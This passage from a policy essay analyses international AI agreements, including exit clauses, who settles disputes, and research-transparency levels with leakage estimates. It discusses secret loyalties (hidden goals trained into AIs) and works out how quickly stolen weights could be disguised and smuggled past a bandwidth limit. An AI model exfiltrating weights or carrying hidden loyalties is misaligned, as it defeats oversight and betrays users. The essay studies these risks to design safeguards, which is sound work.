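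A dramatic result of that kind could justify a pause, but its absence wouldn't justify ending one. Most real evidence will be less clear, so the outcome will often depend on which side has to prove its case. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose lets development continue while the institutes are unsure, whereas an agreement with exit conditions keeps the limit in place.

### Finke's recommendation

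Finke would leave the conditions until later. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose them. They would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they agreed on limits. AI moves much faster, so his limits would apply from the start. A defender of MIRI's treaty similarly thinks that detailed conditions written today would be falsely precise, and that people who know more should decide later.

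Waiting seems right, but under the five-year deadline, a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse to extend the agreement, and let the limits expire. Finke warns that under any fixed time limit, companies could prepare to speed up on the day it ends, and his own deadline would also allow this. If the limits continued by default, a country that wanted a permanent halt could block every condition, so fewer governments would sign. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide if unanimity seemed too unlikely, though the United States and China would probably both insist on being in it.

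The schedule also assumes that five to seven years is enough to work out what safe development requires, whereas MIRI's treaty allows decades. The shorter period fits estimates of how long an agreement is likely to last better than it fits the difficulty of the problem.

Members could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made this necessary. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave the clause out.

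*Article XV* of a stricter draft treaty would require a country that withdrew to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A superpower that had decided to leave probably wouldn't hand over its chips. Still, the rule would make it harder for a country to legally withdraw and rejoin the race, which a four-month notice period allows.

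### Who decides

Conditions don't help much if nobody can settle disputes over whether a company has met them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that Plan A is only half of a deal. The plan describes in detail how governments would track chips and destroy each other's data centres, but includes almost nothing on how they would decide what companies may do with the chips before resorting to such attacks.

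The critic's main example is a dispute in the scenario over continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while people are using it. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on the technique. It would be very valuable but would undermine safety cases, because they rely on testing a model before release. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the American president and Xi Jinping, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. In the scenario, practices are generally banned if most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe.

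The critic objects that countries make agreements partly so that the more powerful country doesn't decide everything. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a disputes procedure that is supposed to produce different results from those the more powerful country could impose. Without something similar, governments would have less reason to sign, and we would have little reason to expect wise decisions. In the story, the Consortium repeatedly chooses sensibly, for example by deciding that publicly released AIs should be bad at AI research, but nothing in its decision process makes this likely.

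One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had made the right choice, but that he or she would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. Even without a better system, the author argued, countries would be better off than they are now if they could see each other's research and threaten each other's data centres.

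That may be true once the agreement is in force, but the critic was asking whether anyone would sign it. A leader who signed would exchange an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one, since a rival could cripple the country's economy at any time, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, for example, China might gain from destroying both sides' data centres. Nuclear deterrence also works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas leaders in a dispute over continual learning would have to rely on experts who disagreed with each other.

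The critic suspects that any rule acceptable to one superpower would be unacceptable to the other. A simple default might still settle many cases. If no company could use a new technique until both regulators had approved it, the two presidents wouldn't need to talk to keep continual learning off the market in 2031. The same rule could apply to each increase in the capability ceiling. This default treats the two countries equally and favours caution when they disagree. But it gives each a veto, which either could use to demand concessions on trade or Taiwan in return for approving a harmless technique.

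## How much AI research to make public

A regulator can only veto a new technique if it knows the technique exists. In every version of Plan A, American and Chinese inspectors would see enough of each other's research to enforce the agreement. It is less clear how much everyone else should see. Publishing more helps outsiders check the companies and their regulators, but it also helps covert projects.

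*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, compares three levels of openness. All three keep the model weights secret and let the public use the finished AIs. The group considers this access perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn much more from using a model than from reading its test results. A halt would need none of the three, because there would be no large-scale research to publish.

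### The three levels

The group recommends **total research transparency**. Companies would develop AI at research sites, separate from the data centres that serve customers. Each site would have a closed database for the weights, the model's internal calculations, and some of the training data and settings. No human, including the company's researchers, could look inside it. An open database would hold everything else, including the code and the AIs' written reasoning. People on site could read it directly. Anyone else could request material, or pay an AI to search it and write a report, and whatever left the site would go into a free public record. Members of the public could also buy computing time there and run the same experiments as the company's staff.

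Each site could send out only about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for shares of that bandwidth. The limit is meant to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, but it would be weak on its own, because a trillion one-byte weights would take only about twelve days to copy at that speed. But everything sent out would become public, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary text or code. If the thief bought all the bandwidth and could hide one byte of weights in every hundred bytes sent, the theft would take about three years. Stealing ten trillion weights would take about thirty, which fits Alexander's estimate of decades. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion complains that nobody has calculated how much a thief could hide this way, and thinks the calculation is possible.

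Under **filtered transparency**, researchers would work inside a guarded site with auditors from both countries. The auditors could see enough to judge whether the work was safe, but the public would get only redacted versions of their reports. Both governments would have to approve each report, so either could hold back something embarrassing. The researchers could go home, and the group expects most leaks to come from what the researchers remember.

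**Algorithmic security** would stop those leaks by keeping the researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their outside contact. A detailed report might have secrets hidden in it, so the auditors would send out almost nothing. One of the scenario's co-authors imagines them sending a single yes or no from time to time. Everyone else would have to trust auditors they couldn't question.

The group thinks it is very hard to keep algorithms secret from a determined government. It would rather slow the discovery of new ones than rely on hiding them.

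### How much would leak

The same co-author has estimated, for each level, what a covert project could use and how much of the information relevant to safety decisions would reach the wider world.

| Level | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights protected | Total progress usable by a covert project | Safety information made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% | 90% |
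| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which a covert project can benefit from only by stealing weights:

total leaked = 0.5 × algorithms leaked + 0.5 × (100% − weights protected).

For total research transparency, this gives 33.5 + 5 = 38.5 percent, which the co-author reports as 38.

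His table labels the first column "defended" instead of "leaked", which must be a slip, because the *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the same three figures as the fraction leaked. Also, if they were the fraction defended, the totals would be about 22, 27 and 43 percent, and the most secretive arrangement would leak the most.

The even split matters a lot because Plan A is supposed to get most of its progress from compute. If compute provided three-quarters of it, total research transparency would leak about 24 percent, the same as filtered transparency does in the table. Governments that steered companies this far towards compute could therefore publish everything without helping a covert project more than the co-author expects filtering to help it.

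Filtering also looks like a poor compromise on these figures. Moving from total to filtered transparency gives up 50 points of public information to prevent 14 points of leakage, or about 3.6 points of information for each point of leakage. Moving from there to algorithmic security gives up only about 2.4. Anyone who accepts the first trade should therefore accept the second, so someone who valued each point equally would choose either total transparency or algorithmic security. But the first few facts that reach the public may be much more valuable than the last few, and governments could adjust how much they black out. The estimates are also very rough. The group says its members aren't security experts and would like forecasts from people who are, including forecasts of how quickly the leaks would happen.

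### The case for publishing

The group mainly argues that making research public would help regulators make better decisions, for example about whether a line of alignment research was worth the capabilities it might add. If companies kept their research secret, officials could consult few experts who didn't work for the companies they were regulating. Having rival companies check each other would help, but every company would have a reason to oppose rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, academics, courts and other governments could also look for mistakes. The co-author thinks this might be worth several years of slowdown.

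This argument is convincing for safety cases, where one outsider who spots a false assumption can change the decision, but less so for political decisions. The American and Chinese regulators who disagreed about continual learning had the same public evidence, but their presidents still had to settle the matter.

Publication would also let countries keep separate regulators, as Plan A intends, instead of creating a single global one. A global regulator that knew companies' secrets but couldn't share them would have to ask everyone to trust its judgement. If it didn't know the secrets, it could only make crude rules, such as limits on compute.

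Publication is also central to Plan A's aim of spreading control of powerful AI. The co-author imagines AI becoming more like the car industry, with many firms in many countries. Open records would help the public tell whether a regulator was punishing a company it disliked or responding to real evidence of danger.

The group believes publication would "basically" eliminate secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions or goals that make an AI serve its developer or a government against its users. That seems too strong, because a company could put a secret loyalty into the training data, and a significant share of those data would stay in the closed database. American and Chinese monitors would record every step of training, so the company would run a serious risk of exposure, but the public couldn't check the closed data.

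Publication should also reduce the incentive to race. A company today might develop AI that thinks in neuralese because it expects a competitor to do so. Under total research transparency, it would immediately see any serious attempt by a competitor, and would gain little from its own attempt because competitors would see that too. Under filtered transparency, the company could again keep the advantage to itself, and it would also have a motive to persuade its auditors that neuralese was safe.

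One reader thinks the group exaggerates this effect because it neglects the advantage of being first. Even if rivals read about a method the day a company discovers it, they still have to train a model with it, and the company could sell its own model in the meantime. This is another reason to think that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, as Romeo Dean conceded on the podcast Buying Into the Singularity.

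Openness can also speed up a field by letting researchers build on each other's work. The critic who wants to restrict what researchers share points out that Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic then built their businesses on it. Kokotajlo was open to such restrictions if they had enough political support and there were a way to deal with the harm to public debate.

### Cotra's experience of partial openness

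Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that total research transparency "sounds really nice" and would radically simplify both making and enforcing rules about alignment. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, and has seen what happens when companies decide how much to reveal. She had just spent months on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assesses the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems.

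METR had to show in advance that each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk of misalignment, so it had to plan its argument before it knew the facts and then write questions to fit. It could ask whether a company's models were built to think in neuralese, and all four participants (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) said that theirs were not. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed a problem that nobody at METR had thought of.

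Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. The companies could also redact whatever they liked, so for months only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When METR first tested a company's defences from inside, the group was a single employee, who spent three weeks trying not to reveal anything in meetings with his manager. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

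Cotra expects enforcement to become almost trivial once people agree that a practice is dangerous, because outsiders could see whether a company was doing it. Rules could also be less precise. For example, many companies have said that they don't intend to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, and several have reported training on it by accident. Nobody can define "too much" precisely, but researchers at rival companies could recognise a clear case and report it as it happened. She also thinks the public has a right to know how companies train systems that will make millions of important decisions a day, and that openness would make it much harder to hide secret loyalties in AIs that governments and armies depend on.

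She doesn't expect governments to require total research transparency. They would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks the likely result is a more limited system of independent auditors, which METR is already trying to develop. She believes auditors can accomplish a lot, especially if they work inside the companies, but that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether we can trust very powerful AIs.

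Her account is some of the best evidence in this debate because it describes something that has happened, but it is partly evidence against voluntary openness. Plan A's version of filtered transparency would give auditors a legal right to see the research, and companies couldn't decide alone what to black out. That would remove the lawyers and the narrow questions, but a small group would still have to work in isolation, and for years instead of months.

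### Objections and replies

The reader who raised the first-mover advantage also worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A technique published in 2032 might make a model that people downloaded in 2026 dangerous, and applying it might not take many chips. In *AI 2040*, inspectors account for companies with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. At the speeds assumed in MIRI's treaty, a company just below that size would need about ten hours to do all the further training the treaty allows on an older model.

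The one reply in the discussion took no position on this. In another exchange, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan A would still work fairly well without its ban on new open-weight models, so the group may consider the danger small. The danger probably is small if nearly all progress depends on scale. But nobody can withdraw the models already in circulation, so a government that published everything would be relying on that assumption about scale.

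Publication could also reduce safety research, because a company has less reason to fund a safety technique that rivals can copy for free. The co-author suggests large government subsidies, or patents of varying length that would let the inventor deploy more capable models for a time. Subsidies seem better, because rewarding safety work with permission to deploy stronger AI would restore some of the competition that publication is meant to reduce.

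The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also admits that companies that couldn't hide their results might avoid research that could make them look bad, such as tests of how their models misbehave. This problem seems manageable, since outsiders could buy computing time and run the tests themselves.

Companies would lose property and might demand compensation. The co-author thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback, and that companies would probably prefer openness to nationalisation. He also suggests making them publish their methods as patents, which competitors could read but not use for some years. That would protect their income from law-abiding rivals. But a covert project would ignore the patents, so they would not reduce leakage. Companies would also have a profit motive to look for new algorithms again.

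The plan also raises privacy concerns, because it exposes people's use of AI as well as companies' research. Customers doing ordinary work with AIs behind the frontier could have their conversations deleted. But AIs that built robots or chip-making equipment, or did research relevant to engineered pandemics, would leave records, which guards would carry to the research sites for safety researchers to study. The critic who asked whether Plan A is really a deal says it would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide serve consumers with a firm guarantee of deletion, compared with up to 100 billion without one. Governments could physically tap nearly all of this computing power, and the critic finds no mechanism to make them keep their privacy promises.

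A member of the project replied that Plan A could work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. They thought only Plan S could plausibly be less worrying. Another commenter doubted that the privacy rules would survive, because the governments running the agreement could both gain power by dropping them together. Publishing research wouldn't prevent this, although it might help people notice.

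Another objection is that publication can't be undone. One reader notes that total research transparency is nearly the opposite of protecting AI companies against hackers, and that there are plausible arguments for both. The reader argues that people this uncertain should prefer a policy they can change later.

Computer security offers a partial precedent. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes how security researchers developed norms for weighing openness against its possible harms, and discusses what the AI community can learn from them. This took decades, and the process is still imperfect. Software makers can also usually fix a flaw after someone publishes it, but there may be no fix for a published method of building dangerous AI.

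### When a government can afford to publish

The group chooses total research transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. A government with the opposite worry should publish less. The table uses the earlier model of a covert project to estimate roughly how much difference publishing less would make. It shows how long a project would take to reach superintelligence if, when it began, it was a year away at racing speed. The estimates assume that legal algorithms improve at half the historical rate and that the project gets the share of that progress which the group expects to leak.

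| Level | Covert project with 200 times less compute | Covert project with 30 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 10 years | 6 years |
| Filtered transparency | 13 years | 7 years |
| Algorithmic security | 26 years | 10 years |

The two governments could reasonably publish their AI research if they were confident that any hidden project had at least 200 times less compute and that they would probably find it within ten years. If they couldn't rule out a hidden project with only 30 times less compute, total research transparency would be reckless for an agreement meant to last until 2040. Filtering what they published would gain only about a year, so they would need algorithmic security, a halt or much better inspections.

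Secrecy could also backfire. If filtered transparency led to worse regulation, and legal algorithms improved at the full historical rate, a covert project with 200 times less compute would finish in about eight years, two years sooner than under total research transparency with better regulation. None of the three levels would stop a covert project from training its model on the answers of publicly available AIs.

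Governments should become more confident that they can detect covert projects as inspectors trace more chips, but research can't be withdrawn once it is published. That is a good reason to begin with filtered transparency and open up later. But new regulators would most need outside help in the first few years, when governments would know least about covert projects. Regulators could partly solve this by publishing safety cases and test results from the start, and holding back training code until they were satisfied with the count of chips.

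The two governments could also try to settle the question before signing. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the group's model of covert projects as its current best guess, and says that improving the analysis and finding more ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects are both very tractable. Both governments would have to accept the answer. If Washington thought a large covert Chinese project was impossible but Beijing still feared an American one, Beijing would have good reason to keep its research secret, and Washington would be unlikely to publish alone.
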